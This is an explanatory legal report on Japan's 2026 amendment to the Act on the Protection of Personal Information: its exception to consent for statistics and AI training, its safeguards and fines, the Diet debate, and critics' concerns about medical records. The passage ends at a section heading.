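# Safeguards and penalties in Japan's 2026 privacy amendment for AI data use

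## What the 2026 amendment changed and when it takes effect

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which dates from 2003, is Japan's general privacy law. It governs how businesses, and now public bodies, collect, use and share information about people. It also covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in order to offer them goods or services, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act, though most of the changes have yet to take effect. The amendment will let organisations collect and share personal data, including medical histories and criminal records, for statistics and AI development without asking the people concerned. It also adds protections for children, rules on facial recognition and the first administrative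 fines in Japanese privacy law.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (個人情報保護委員会, "the Commission"), an independent panel, enforces the Act. Its annual report to the Diet, *令和７年度年次報告* (2026), describes its mission as protecting individuals' rights and interests while taking account of how useful personal information is, for instance to new industries. The Commission receives reports of data leaks, inspects public bodies, advises businesses and can order them to stop a violation. Until now its orders have carried little financial threat, because a business that stops when ordered keeps what it earned. The Commission also writes binding rules under the Act, and the 2026 amendment leaves much of its detail to those rules.

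### Personal information, personal data and sensitive information

Personal information, the Act's widest category, is information about a living person that identifies them, alone or when easily combined with other information. Personal data is personal information in a database or ordered file where people can be looked up. For example, the details on a loose business card are personal information, and they become personal data once a clerk types them into a searchable customer list. The distinction matters because the main restriction on passing information to others applies to personal data.

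Sensitive information, which the Act calls "special care-required", covers matters that could expose a person to discrimination, such as race, creed, medical history and criminal record. It can overlap with the other two categories. For example, a named diagnosis in a hospital's patient database is personal information, personal data and sensitive information at once. Facial recognition data is not in the sensitive category, so the amendment regulates it separately.

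A phone number or a cookie identifier (a code that a website stores in a visitor's browser) often doesn't identify anyone by itself. The Act puts such details in a class of information about individuals that carries few duties.

### Where the old law required consent

The Act does not demand consent for every use of personal information. A business that specifies a purpose may generally collect ordinary personal information and use it for that purpose without asking. Consent becomes necessary at particular points, which the Commission's secretariat set out in the Commission's *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026), a set of slides from January on the coming reform:

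- Article 18 requires it when a business wants to use personal information for a purpose beyond the one it specified.
- Article 20(2) requires it for collecting sensitive information.
- Article 27(1) requires it for giving personal data to a third party.

Each rule has exceptions, including legal obligations, emergencies and academic research. An opt-out system also lets list brokers pass on personal data without consent if they register with the Commission and stop when a person objects. The Act has no general balancing test. European law lets an organisation process data where its "legitimate interests" outweigh those of the person, but PwC Legal Japan stresses that the APPI has no equivalent for transfers to third parties. A Japanese company therefore needs either consent or an exception named in the Act to share personal data.

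These rules applied to AI developers in two common situations. One is web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk, which supplies much of the text that language models learn from. Pages about people mention illnesses, convictions and beliefs, and Article 20(2) covers collecting that information. The Act already exempted sensitive information published by the person concerned, a public body or a news organisation, but not what an acquaintance had posted on a forum, and a scraper working through millions of pages can hardly tell the two apart. In June 2023 the Commission warned OpenAI about the material it gathered for machine learning, as the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe recounts in 渡邉 (2026), *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a newsletter on the finished law. The Commission asked the company to delete sensitive information, or make the people in it unidentifiable, before turning the material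 into a training dataset.

The other situation is pooling, such as when two hospital groups and an insurer want to train one model on their combined records. Each transfer to the developer gives personal data to a third party, so each organisation needs the consent of every patient or customer in its files. The transfer may also breach Article 18, because people provided their data for treatment or insurance. The partners could instead hire the developer as a contractor, which the Act does not count as a third party. But a contractor may only do its clients' work, which according to Watanabe excludes both mixing several clients' data and training a general-purpose model. Lawyers had not settled how much the contractor route allowed. Legal 500's *Japan*, a practitioners' guide to the bill, identifies this question and the scraping of sensitive information as the two uncertainties that the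 reform appears meant to resolve.

### What organisations may now do without consent

Under the statistics exception, a business may collect sensitive information without consent if it is already public, and a provider may share personal data without consent, whether or not it is public, so long as the recipient uses it only to make statistics or comparable general results. Many summaries of the law miss that the restriction to public material applies only to collecting. According to Watanabe, the government confirmed to the Diet that AI development can qualify and that the shared data can include unpublished medical histories with names attached. In place of consent, the Act imposes conditions such as public notice, a written agreement between provider and recipient, and a ban on other uses.

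Smaller relaxations apply outside statistics and AI. An organisation will no longer need consent where the circumstances in which it obtained the information show that a use clearly does not go against the person's wishes and so does not harm their rights. The Commission's examples are a booking site that passes a guest's name to the hotel and a bank that sends a customer's details abroad with a remittance. Neither service can be provided without sharing the data, but the old text requires consent for both. The exception will cover only cases defined in Commission rules. Diet committees adopted non-binding supplementary resolutions with the bill, asking the government to spell out the limits in those rules and keep such uses to the minimum necessary. According to Legal 500, the word "clearly" will probably set a fairly high bar where many parties handle the same data.

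Organisations could already act without consent to protect life, body or property, improve public health or support children's healthy development, but only when consent was difficult to obtain. The amendment also lets them rely on other "reasonable grounds" for not asking. The Commission gives the example of an organisation that has removed names and bound the recipient to confidentiality, so that the use does not unduly harm the person. Legal 500 suggests the new test could help when a foreign court or regulator requests records, because a company that has its customers' addresses struggles to show that asking them would be difficult. This change may prove broader in practice than the exception for expected uses, because the Commission plans to explain it through examples in guidelines, whereas binding rules will set the scope of that exception.

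The amendment also adds hospitals and clinics to the academic research institutions that the Act allows to handle personal information for research without consent. The old definition included universities, learned societies and university hospitals but not ordinary community hospitals, where much clinical research takes place. The purpose must still be research. In Watanabe's reading, a project whose real aim is product development or sales does not qualify, even if it is labeled a study.

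The amendment also eases rules in two areas unrelated to consent. After a data leak, an organisation may use an alternative to notifying each affected person if the risk to them is low, such as when only internal ID numbers are leaked. A contractor that only carries out a client's instructions, such as a data-entry firm, is exempt from most of the Act's duties if its contract meets set conditions, but it must still keep the data secure and handle it only for the contracted work.

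### The protections that came with it

Watanabe sums up the design as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit. The table lists the main additions.

| Area | What the amendment adds | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | Consent and notices go through a legal representative; stop-use requests become easier | 35(9), 40-2, 58-3 |
| Facial-feature data | Advance notice, easier stop-use requests, no transfers under the opt-out system | 16(5), 21-2, 27(2), 35(7) |
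| Contractors | A direct ban on using a client's data beyond the job | 30-3 |
| Contact details and online identifiers | A ban on deceptive collection and harmful use, even where they identify nobody | 31-2 |
| Opt-out transfers | List brokers must check who the recipient is and what it wants the data for | 27(7), 27(8) |
| Commission orders | Earlier emergency orders, and orders to inform the people affected | 148 |
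| Administrative fines | A payment equal to the gain, in serious cases involving more than 1,000 people | 148-3 |
| Criminal law | A new crime of obtaining personal information by fraud, force or intrusion; longer maximum sentences | 176, 178–180 |

Some of these changes address problems other than the loss of consent. The checks on list brokers target "dark lists" used for robberies and fraud, and the facial-data rules mainly concern cameras in shops, stations and offices. Misuse of the statistics exception, however, can lead to an administrative fine.

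### From review to Act No. 56

A 2020 amendment requires the government to review the Act every three years, and the 2026 law came out of the review that began in November 2023. The Commission published an interim summary in June 2024, and an expert panel reported that December on administrative fines and on group lawsuits, in which a certified consumer organisation would sue on behalf of many people. In June 2025 the Cabinet called for an early bill. In its national AI plan of 23 December 2025, the Cabinet tied the bill directly to AI by committing to examine how consent should work for AI development that counts as making statistics.

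The Commission's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), the policy direction on which the bill rests, set out the outline on 9 January 2026, with fines but no group lawsuits. The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April and sent it to the Diet the same day. The lower house passed it on 26 May. An upper house committee voted down an attempt to remove sensitive information from the statistics exception, and the full chamber passed the government's text on 10 July. The governing coalition, led by the Liberal Democratic Party, had the support of two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, according to *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against the bill. The government promulgated the law on 17 July as Act No. 56 of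 2026.

The Cabinet approved the bill in April, and the Diet enacted it three months later. Accounts that say Japan passed the law in April confuse the two steps. Headlines made this easy to do, such as Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*, although the article itself correctly credits the decision to the Cabinet. *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, which the lawyers Tanaka and Wachi wrote after the bill was submitted, still describes enactment as expected later in the session.

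### When the rules start

Only preparatory provisions, such as those that let the government begin drafting orders, took effect on promulgation. A small group of provisions, including some of the penalty provisions, takes effect on 17 January 2027. One of these bans lying to a list broker that asks who a recipient is and what it wants the data for, with a non-criminal penalty of up to 100,000 yen. The administrative fines do not start on that date. Digital service of official notices also begins on 17 January, according to *改正個人情報保護法に備える* (Yoshida, 2026), a guide for corporate IT departments.

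They belong to the main part of the law, together with the statistics exception and the rules on facial data and contractors. The Cabinet must bring that part into force by 16 July 2028, on a date it will set by order. Until then the old consent rules apply, so a developer that relies on the new exception today would be breaking the law. The fines will not apply to conduct before the starting date. Facial data notices that companies give and consents they obtain beforehand can remain valid if they meet the new standard, and a similar provision covers children's data. No such provision covers contracts with data processors, so Watanabe advises companies to begin with their long-running ones.

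The Commission presented a roadmap for the detailed rules on 31 July 2026. MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026) reported in August that a Cabinet Order would set the method for calculating fines, and Commission rules would set the conditions for using data without consent. By 1 October, the Commission's secretariat had drafted principles for the rules on the statistics exception, contractors and leak notices in *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026). It left the guidelines and the rules on fines for later meetings. As of early December 2026, the Cabinet does not appear to have set a starting date for the main part of the amendment.

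## The Commission's case: limits on use in place of consent

The Commission proposed to waive the consent requirement on condition that the parties use the data only to produce general results, such as statistics, and it counted some AI development as such a use. *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について*, its policy paper of 5 February 2025, observed that businesses increasingly want to pool their data and analyse it together. The Commission argued that making or using statistics that are no longer linked to particular people is unlikely to harm anyone's rights. For example, a woman could lose a job if an employer saw a record naming her as diabetic, but a finding that diabetes is more common among night-shift workers doesn't reveal whether she has it.

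In its January 2026 policy direction, the Commission took the general approach that how much say people have over a use of their data should depend on whether that use affects their rights. Under the old law, by contrast, a clinic needs the same permission to send patient records to a statistics project as to sell them to an advertiser, unless a listed exception applies.

Supporters of the change also argue that nobody can ask millions of people for consent. The Commission's two papers do not rely on this argument, but Watanabe and three other lawyers at his firm call individual consent physically impossible for a crawl of billions of web pages (渡邉, 越田 and colleagues, 2026, *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*). They add that anonymising records before sharing them is expensive and loses information. The argument is strongest for scraping, because a scraper rarely has any way to contact the people on the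 pages it copies. Hospitals and insurers usually have an address for each patient or customer, so they could ask, although it would be slow and expensive and many people would not reply.

Another claim is that limits on use protect people better than a consent form, and the text of the law partly supports this. Under the ordinary rules, a business may change its purpose to one reasonably related to the original. Watanabe and colleagues note that material gathered to train a model is often reused in benchmarks, sales demonstrations and ad targeting, and that companies disagree about what counts as "related". The exception removes this leeway by holding an organisation to the purpose it has published. The organisation may update its notice, generally in advance, but the new use must still count as making statistics. A patient's record shared under the exception can therefore have tighter limits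 on its later use than one shared with consent, although the patient asked for consent could have refused. The limits protect people only if recipients obey them or the Commission finds out when they don't.

### The government's separate aim

Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, answered questions about the bill in the Diet for a government that wanted more AI development in Japan. The Cabinet promised Japan's revival through trustworthy AI in the subtitle of its December 2025 AI plan, which the Commission quotes in an appendix to the January policy direction. The plan lists the privacy bill among measures to speed up the use of AI and smooth its development. According to the magazine FACTA, the opposition lawmaker Akira Nagatsuma told Matsumoto in late May that he was doing whatever businesses wanted, which cast doubt on Matsumoto's position as the minister responsible for the Commission.

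The Commission's reasoning and the government's aim both support the bill, but they do not justify every part of it equally. Opponents asked why AI developers would not need certification, when a separate law requires it of businesses that handle medical research data. The government replied that certification would restrict entry and defeat the purpose of promoting data use, as Watanabe reports in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告*, a July 2026 newsletter on the Diet debates. That reply depends on the government's aim of increasing AI development. The Commission's argument that the results are low-risk is compatible with certification, since checking developers in advance would not make their statistics riskier.

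### What counts as making statistics

Everything in the exception depends on the definition in Article 2(13). Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, translates the defined term as "statistical processing" and calls it "not a free pass". An activity must meet all four elements:

1. It uses a large volume of information. Assessing a handful of people one by one is unlikely to qualify.
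2. It extracts details from that information and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them to find trends or characteristics of the whole. Copying several customer lists into one database would not be enough.
3. The result is not information about an individual.
4. The activity poses little risk to people's rights and falls within a class set by Commission rules.

The third element is strict because "information about an individual" covers more than information that identifies someone. If a company removes the names from its customer file but keeps one row per person, with age, town and purchases, each row still describes an individual. The file is therefore not a statistical result, but a table of average spending by town would be one. The government told the Diet that results under the exception must be more general than pseudonymised or anonymised information, the Act's two existing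 categories of processed data.

The fourth element gives the Commission control over the exception's reach. Until it writes the rules, no activity can meet the definition. In the draft of 1 October 2026, its secretariat describes a qualifying activity as one that produces statistics or an AI model with no link to particular individuals, carried out by an organisation with systems to:

- prevent use for other purposes
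- prevent unlawful transfers to third parties
- keep the data secure and stop anyone from restoring the original data
- delete data that it no longer needs.

This makes the safeguards part of the definition. If the final rules keep the approach, a developer with no system for deleting data would not be making statistics in the legal sense, even if its model contained no information about any individual. It would need consent like any other business.

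The Diet gave the Commission mixed instructions on how broadly to define the class. The lower house committee asked the government not to interpret the concept so narrowly that the exception shrank in practice. Seven weeks later, the upper house committee dropped that request and asked for a "proper" interpretation. It also asked the government to take full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information about them. Both committees warned against discouraging AI research and business too much.

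### From the first transfer to the finished result

The low-risk argument applies to the finished statistics or model. Before then, a recipient may hold thousands of named medical histories, which are as dangerous as they would be with any other holder. The conditions in Articles 30-2 and 31-3 cover this period.

Article 30-2 covers collecting public sensitive information and sharing it between a provider and a recipient. Watanabe and colleagues think that restricted posts and pages deleted before scraping probably do not count as "public". Article 31-3 extends the sharing provision to details such as cookie identifiers and browsing histories. Public bodies have a parallel rule for the records they hold.

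Either way, the organisation must need the information for making statistics, and for a transfer the recipient's whole purpose must be statistical. A recipient that wants the same records for research and for marketing cannot use the exception. According to the October draft, a provider must also hold back high-risk data that the project doesn't need, unless removing it is technically difficult. Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, told the Diet, for example, that scans used to track pancreatic cancer don't need patients' names. He declined to require the removal of names in every case, because much hospital data is unstructured, such as doctors' free-text notes, and cleaning all of it would burden the hospitals.

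Both parties must publish who they are and what they intend to make, and they must agree in writing, on paper or electronically, that the transfer is only for making statistics. The secretariat considers it "desirable" for them to confirm and record the planned result, the data fields it requires and the recipient's safeguards, but they have no duty to do so. A one-line agreement might therefore satisfy the Act while giving the provider little to check the recipient against.

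After the transfer, the recipient may use the data only as far as the published project requires. It may not pass the data on except in limited cases, such as when the law requires it. A business that scraped public sensitive information may share it once under the exception, and the recipient may not share it again under that exception. The recipient may hire a contractor to process the data but must supervise the contractor. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the exception creates no open market in data, because each transfer goes to a named recipient for a stated project.

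The Act's ordinary duties to secure data, supervise staff and handle complaints also apply. For the specific duty to stop anyone from restoring the original data, the government pointed the Diet to privacy-enhancing technologies such as federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the model updates, not the records. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the output reveals little about whether any one person was in the data. The government did not make these technologies compulsory, but said the Commission would study how well they work and how to encourage businesses to adopt them.

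A foreign company can be a recipient only if it has a system for protecting the data to a standard equivalent to the Act's. The provider must also make sure the company keeps to that standard, and publish information about the transfer. The government told the Diet that the exception does not loosen the existing rules on transfers abroad. So a hospital could send records to an American AI developer without asking its patients, provided the developer had such a system and both sides met the other conditions.

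### Training a language model and scoring job applicants

The two hospital groups and the insurer that want to train one model on their combined records could have the developer pre-train a general language model on millions of clinical notes and insurance claims. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. The numbers come to reflect patterns across the whole collection, such as grammar, medical vocabulary and which drugs usually follow which diagnosis.

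Watanabe and colleagues consider pre-training likely to qualify for the exception, subject to the Commission's rules on low-risk activities. Their reasons are that it extracts patterns from a large volume of data, that the resulting numbers describe language and medicine in general, and that these numbers are not information about an individual if nobody can recover individual records from the model. The hospitals, the insurer and the developer would then publish the project, sign the agreement and remove names where they can easily do so. The developer would use the records only to train the model and delete them when it no longer needed them. The hospitals would also have to consider doctors' duty of confidentiality. The health ministry told the Diet that meeting the exception's conditions counts in a doctor's favour but is not decisive.

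Later stages of development need their own analysis. Watanabe and colleagues say that further training may qualify for the exception if it gives the model general knowledge of a field, but may not if it adapts the model to one person's tastes or browsing history. They say the exception does not cover the documents that a finished model looks up to answer a question, or the personal details that users type into it. They call it dangerous to assume that all AI development counts as making statistics.

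Suppose a recruitment company collects public posts about 5,000 job applicants, including mentions of illness and religion, and has a model score each applicant. This activity fails the third element because each score is information about one applicant. Comparing many people or securing the data well would not change that. The government confirmed in the Diet that the definition excludes individual scoring and personal advertising, even if a business labels the work "statistics" or "AI training". The company would therefore need the applicants' consent to collect their sensitive information, unless another exception in the Act applied.

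A harder case lies between the two examples. A developer could pool past employment records to train a general hiring model, delete the records, and sell the model to employers who use it to score applicants. Watanabe and colleagues would probably rule this out if the developer had originally collected the data for something else. If the developer published the hiring model as its purpose from the start, the answer is less clear, because training produces general patterns and the scoring happens later, with data the applicants supply. The definition alone limits what the analysis produces much more effectively than it limits how a buyer uses the model. The Commission could exclude such models through its rules on low-risk activities. The Act's existing ban on improper use may also help, since the government told the Diet that it can cover AI that leads to unlawful discrimination.

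### The 2023 warning to OpenAI

The Commission took a stricter line on public data three years before the amendment. On 1 June 2023, using its power to give guidance under Article 147, it warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent, whether about ChatGPT's users or about anyone else. For the material that OpenAI gathered for machine learning, the Commission asked the company to:

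1. take steps to keep sensitive information out of what it collects
2. reduce any that gets in, as soon as possible after collection
3. delete whatever it still finds, or make the people unidentifiable, before turning the material into a training dataset
4. stop collecting from particular sites or third parties when the person concerned or the Commission asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

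The Commission also told OpenAI not to use sensitive information from the prompts of users who had opted out of training, and to explain its purposes in Japanese.

In his newsletter on the Diet debates, Watanabe argues that the warning and the amendment both point towards removing or disguising sensitive information before training, and he expects the Commission's rules and guidelines to do the same. He and his colleagues advise developers to keep filtering their data and to rely on the exception only for what the filters miss, since it permits collection where there is a need but does not encourage developers to seek out information about people's illnesses.

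The amendment partly continues the approach of the 2023 warning. In 2023 the Commission wanted sensitive information removed from training data completely. Under the amendment, a developer may keep it if the project requires it. A medical model, for instance, has to learn from diagnoses, but a developer that followed the warning's third request to the letter would have to delete them or make every patient unidentifiable first. The amendment does not always require either step. Instead, it sets binding limits on later use, with a possible fine for breaking them, whereas the warning relied on guidance.

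### Contractors may not train on clients' data

The exception would achieve little if an AI company could avoid its conditions by calling itself a contractor. Sharing data with a contractor needs no consent or public notice, and the old law relies mainly on the client to supervise the contractor. Article 25 requires the client to choose a suitable contractor, sign a contract and monitor the work. The Commission reported in January 2026 that this supervision was not working well enough, and that some contractors had used clients' data independently, beyond the work they were hired to do.

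Article 30-3 bars the contractor itself from handling the data beyond what the job requires. The Commission's plan allows exceptions where a law requires the use or an emergency such as a disaster leaves no time to ask. If a bank hires an AI company to build a customer-service model from its call transcripts, the company may train the bank's model on them, but may not add them to the training data for its own general model, use them to improve another client's model or turn them into a test set. Watanabe and colleagues warn that calling such uses "quality improvement" or "safety" will not be enough unless they are part of the contracted work, both in the contract and in practice.

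An AI company that wants the data for its own general model can instead ask the bank to share it under the statistics exception. This changes its legal position considerably:

| | Contractor | Recipient under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The client's job | The recipient's own published statistics or model |
| Training its own general model | Not allowed, unless it is truly part of the job | Allowed, if the training counts as making statistics |
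| Combining data from several organisations | Not allowed for its own purposes | Allowed, within the published project |
| Public notice of the arrangement | Not required | Required from both sides |

The rule will probably most affect ordinary online AI services, many of which store customers' prompts and analyse them to improve the product. Under the Commission's existing guidance, a cloud company that has agreed not to handle the personal data on its servers counts as neither a contractor nor a third party. Watanabe and colleagues doubt that AI services can rely on this if their staff or systems read the logs. Such services are also unlikely to qualify for the lighter duties for contractors that only follow instructions. A general confidentiality clause would not be enough, because the contract must settle every aspect of how the contractor handles the data and give the client a way to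 monitor it. Under the Commission's plan, that monitoring would include prompt reports of any leak.

### Rules still in draft

Most of these conditions are already in the Act, but the Commission has not yet decided which activities count as low-risk, what foreign recipients must have in place and what a contractor's agreement must contain. In its 53-page October draft, the second in a series, the secretariat puts each proposal to the commissioners as a question, and several questions invite additions to its list, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*. Guidelines will explain when an organisation "needs" the data, which may determine how often organisations share named records.

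The Commission planned to consult groups including Consumer Rights Japan and MyDataJapan until mid-October and to hold formal hearings from late October, according to MLex's *Japan's DPA to broaden consultations on amended privacy-law rules* (2026). A draft package for public comment is to follow. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published that package or a later draft of the exception's rules.

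The Commission opened a separate consultation, from 29 October to 27 November, on its general security guidelines. The news site 日本時事新聞 reports that the proposed changes would add multi-factor authentication and tighter limits on administrator accounts to the examples of good practice, and would discourage reusing passwords. Recipients under the exception have the same basic duty to keep data secure as other businesses, so these examples would be relevant to them too.

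## The critics' case: named records can change hands first

Critics of the exception can accept that finished statistics harm nobody and still oppose the law because of the period before the statistics exist, when a second organisation holds the records, possibly with names and addresses attached. The ban on other uses binds that organisation, but it doesn't stop an outsider who breaks into its systems or an employee who copies a file to sell. If a hospital shares a million records with a developer, a thief can attack whichever of the two has weaker security. The patients chose the hospital but had no say over the developer, and they can't change a leaked diagnosis the way they could change a leaked password.

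Leaks are common even among companies that have earned a privacy certificate. JIPDEC's *2025年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2026), a tally by the body that runs Japan's PrivacyMark scheme, covers 10,633 incident reports from 2,021 certified companies in fiscal 2025. Of the 4,013 in the more serious reporting category, 40.7% involved sensitive information. In the breakdown by type, leaks account for 70.1%, and use or sharing beyond the permitted purpose for only 1.0%. Many of the incidents were probably minor, since the total includes deliveries to the wrong address. Companies are also more likely to report a lost parcel than their own misuse of data. Even so, a ban on using data for other purposes appears to leave much of the everyday risk unaddressed. That risk falls under the duty to keep data secure, and the amendment doesn't let the Commission fine a company for poor security alone.

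Critics also object to the scraping of public pages. 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), the office of the upper house member Ryo Koriyama of the Constitutional Democratic Party, argued in slides on the bill that making something public does not mean agreeing to its use in AI training. A woman who describes her depression on an open forum may want to help other patients and may never expect a developer to collect the post. The office warns that gathering and combining such posts makes it easier to identify people and discriminate against them. This objection is weaker than the one about hospital records, because anyone can already read the post, whereas patients tell their doctors about their illnesses in confidence.

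### Consumer groups, lawyers and doctors

Nine consumer organisations, including the national federation Shodanren and the housewives' association Shufuren, criticised the bill in an opinion of 30 April 2026. They said it retreats a long way from the 2024 expert report, according to a summary by 消費者委員会 (2026), the Cabinet Office's consumer panel. They argued that sensitive information, which most needs careful handling, would lose the protection of consent whenever a business cited AI or statistics, and asked for a rethink to prevent discriminatory use. They also wanted stronger rules on profiling, in which a company scores people or infers traits such as beliefs from their behaviour.

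The definition of making statistics partly addresses the groups' complaint about labels, since a business that scores individuals falls outside the exception whatever it calls the work. But the amendment adds no general rule against profiling, and a company can infer an illness from ordinary shopping records without using the exception.

The groups also opposed the relaxed duty to notify people after a leak. The relaxation covers only leaks that pose little risk to the person, and a leak of a named diagnosis is unlikely to qualify. This makes its combination with the exception less alarming than it could look, even though more organisations would hold medical records and fewer leaks would lead to a notice.

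The Japan Federation of Bar Associations also issued an opinion on 16 April, nine days after the Cabinet approved the bill, and the Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom protested on 10 July, the day the Diet enacted it. The Japan Medical Association called the change "extremely dangerous", according to FACTA. A government summary of opinions from April 2025 lists the bar federation and the national associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists among those that had already commented on the review.

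Patients' organisations joined a related discussion in March about which medical data should be available for organisations to use without consent. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026), list the heads of a national federation of cancer patients' groups and of a second patients' group among the participants. Patients have interests on both sides of this question. Someone with a rare cancer may want researchers to pool as many records as possible, and may also fear an employer learning of the illness.

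Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, did not see the amendment as a retreat. He told BUSINESS LAWYERS in *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the drafters had sought a balance between regulation and relaxation. He most valued the step towards effective enforcement.

### The Diet exchange on unpublished medical histories

The critics' main question was whether holders of unpublished medical histories could give them to government bodies, companies and even sole traders, as raw data with names and addresses, without asking the patients. A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party, raised it in a lower house committee on 12 May 2026. According to Watanabe's newsletter on the debates, the government accepted that sensitive information could be shared without consent if the recipient used it only for statistics, and confirmed that recipients could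 include public bodies.

The Alliance then repeatedly asked for a rule requiring providers to remove names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. It wanted pseudonymised records, in which codes or blanks replace identifying details, to be the norm. Matsumoto refused to impose this on every transfer because of the work hospitals would face in removing those details from free text. Members of the governing side shared some of the concern. One Liberal Democrat proposed separate guidelines for medicine and other fields, under which providers would sort the data before sharing it and recipients would delete whatever they didn't need.

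Matsumoto relied instead on the bill's existing condition that a provider may share data only if the recipient needs to handle it to make statistics. A hospital fails this condition if it carelessly sends names that are plainly unnecessary for the project and easy to remove. The transfer would then be unlawful, just as if the hospital had ignored the ordinary consent rule. The government promised to explain the test in guidelines and to require recipients, through Commission rules, to take steps to delete unneeded fields as they work.

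### How much the "need" test secures

The test works well for tidy data. Suppose a hospital keeps blood-test results in a spreadsheet with a column of names, and a developer wants to study how the results change with age. The developer doesn't need the names, and a clerk could delete the column in seconds, so sending the names would be unlawful under Matsumoto's answer.

Identifying details are harder to remove from doctors' notes, because a note may name the patient in one line, a daughter in the next and an employer further down. Software can find and mask many of these details, but it misses some, and checking millions of notes by hand would take years. The October draft bars providers from sharing high-risk data that a project doesn't need, unless removing it is technically difficult. If the Commission decides that masking names in free text is technically difficult, providers can leave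 the names in. Language models learn from this kind of text, so the duty could be weakest for one of the main AI uses of hospital records. The Commission could avoid this by requiring every provider to use at least ordinary masking software, and excusing only the names that the software misses.

The draft is stricter than Matsumoto's answer in one respect. He spoke of names that are "plainly" unnecessary, while the secretariat asks only whether the data is unnecessary. But the draft limits the bar to high-risk data, which his answer did not do. A named medical history should count as high-risk on any sensible reading, but a named list of purchases might not.

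The meaning of "need" is also open. Suppose a developer wants to join a hospital's records to an insurer's claims for the same patients. Names and birth dates would make the matching easy, but the hospital and the insurer could each use the same secret key to convert them into a code and send that instead. The names could stay if "need" means only that they would be helpful, but not if it means that the project couldn't work without them.

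No outside body checks which data fields a project needs before the data is transferred. Koriyama's office points out that the exception relies on the parties' own checks and public notices, and requires no filing with the Commission or approval from it. The parties also have no duty to record which fields the project needs, so an inspector who arrives a year later may find no document explaining why a hospital sent names.

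Under the opposition's general duty to remove names, with exceptions, a hospital that kept them would have to justify its choice. Under the government's need test, the Commission has to show that the project didn't need the names and that the hospital could have removed them. Both approaches lead to the same result in clear cases, but in doubtful ones the opposition's protects the patient and the government's protects the provider.

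Watanabe expects the rules and guidelines to be stricter than the Act and advises companies not to design projects around raw data. The advice is sensible, but careless companies don't have to follow it.

Removing names from medical records makes a stolen file much harder to exploit in bulk, but it does not make the records anonymous. A blackmailer who has names and addresses can contact every patient in the file, but otherwise he has to identify each one from other clues. A file with no names may still show that a 43-year-old man in a small fishing town has Huntington's disease, and his neighbours could work out who he is.

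### Certified businesses under one law, any business under the other

Japan already has a special law for sharing medical data, the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act. Hospitals pass patient records to certified businesses, which process them and supply the results to researchers and companies. Opponents of the 2026 bill complained of a "reversal", because a special law for sensitive data would normally be stricter than the general law, but the bill would let uncertified businesses receive the same patient histories under the general law. The comparison below draws mainly on slides from Koriyama's office.

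| | Special law on medical data | Statistics exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who may collect the records | Businesses that four ministers have screened and certified | Any organisation that meets the conditions |
| Processing | The business anonymises or pseudonymises the data | No general duty to process data before sharing it |
| Staff confidentiality | A legal duty with criminal penalties | No equivalent duty |
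| The patient's say | The patient can refuse | Public notice, but no individual notice or procedure for refusing |

The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The APPI covers every sector, and the exception waives consent only for making statistics. This reply has some merit. Under the special law, a certified business can supply data that still describes individual patients, such as a table with a row for each person's diagnoses and drugs. A recipient under the exception may produce only general results. The special law therefore permits a riskier product, so there is more reason to control who makes it.

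But the difference in products doesn't resolve the complaint about the identifiable records used to make them. A certified business and an ordinary AI developer may both hold such records while they work, and a break-in at either would expose the same patients. Ministers check the business first only under the special law. Certification would take time and keep some companies out, as the government said when it rejected the idea. Those are reasons to accept the risk, but they don't show that it is small.

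Japan also has nine public health databases, including one of insurance claims and one of cancer cases. Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, explains that the government is developing them so that outsiders can use pseudonymised data. He also thinks organisations could use the statistics exception widely in medicine. If so, a developer might find it simpler to negotiate with a hospital group for raw records than to work with the certified businesses. The special law would still be useful to researchers who want to keep patient-level data, which the exception doesn't allow as a final result.

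### Doctors' duty of confidentiality

Even a transfer that satisfies the APPI may break another law. Article 134 of the Penal Code punishes doctors who disclose a patient's secrets without good reason. Koriyama's office argued that the exception would indirectly undermine this duty. A patient tells a doctor about a mental illness, an abortion or an inherited disease because the doctor must keep it secret. Some patients might say less if they knew that the hospital could pass the record to an AI company.

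A parliamentary vice-minister for health told the lower house committee that sharing under the exception does not automatically make a disclosure lawful under the Penal Code. A criminal case would depend on whether the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances, and meeting the exception's conditions would count in the doctor's favour.

The answer preserves the duty, but a hospital that follows every rule in the APPI still cannot be sure that its doctors are safe from prosecution. A cautious hospital may therefore remove names, let patients refuse, or not share records at all. These steps would protect patients, but the exception doesn't require them. The Penal Code offers limited help to patients of less cautious hospitals. Prosecutors cannot bring a case under Article 134 without a complaint from the victim, and a patient who receives no individual notice may never learn that their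 records were shared.

### The defeated amendment and the party positions

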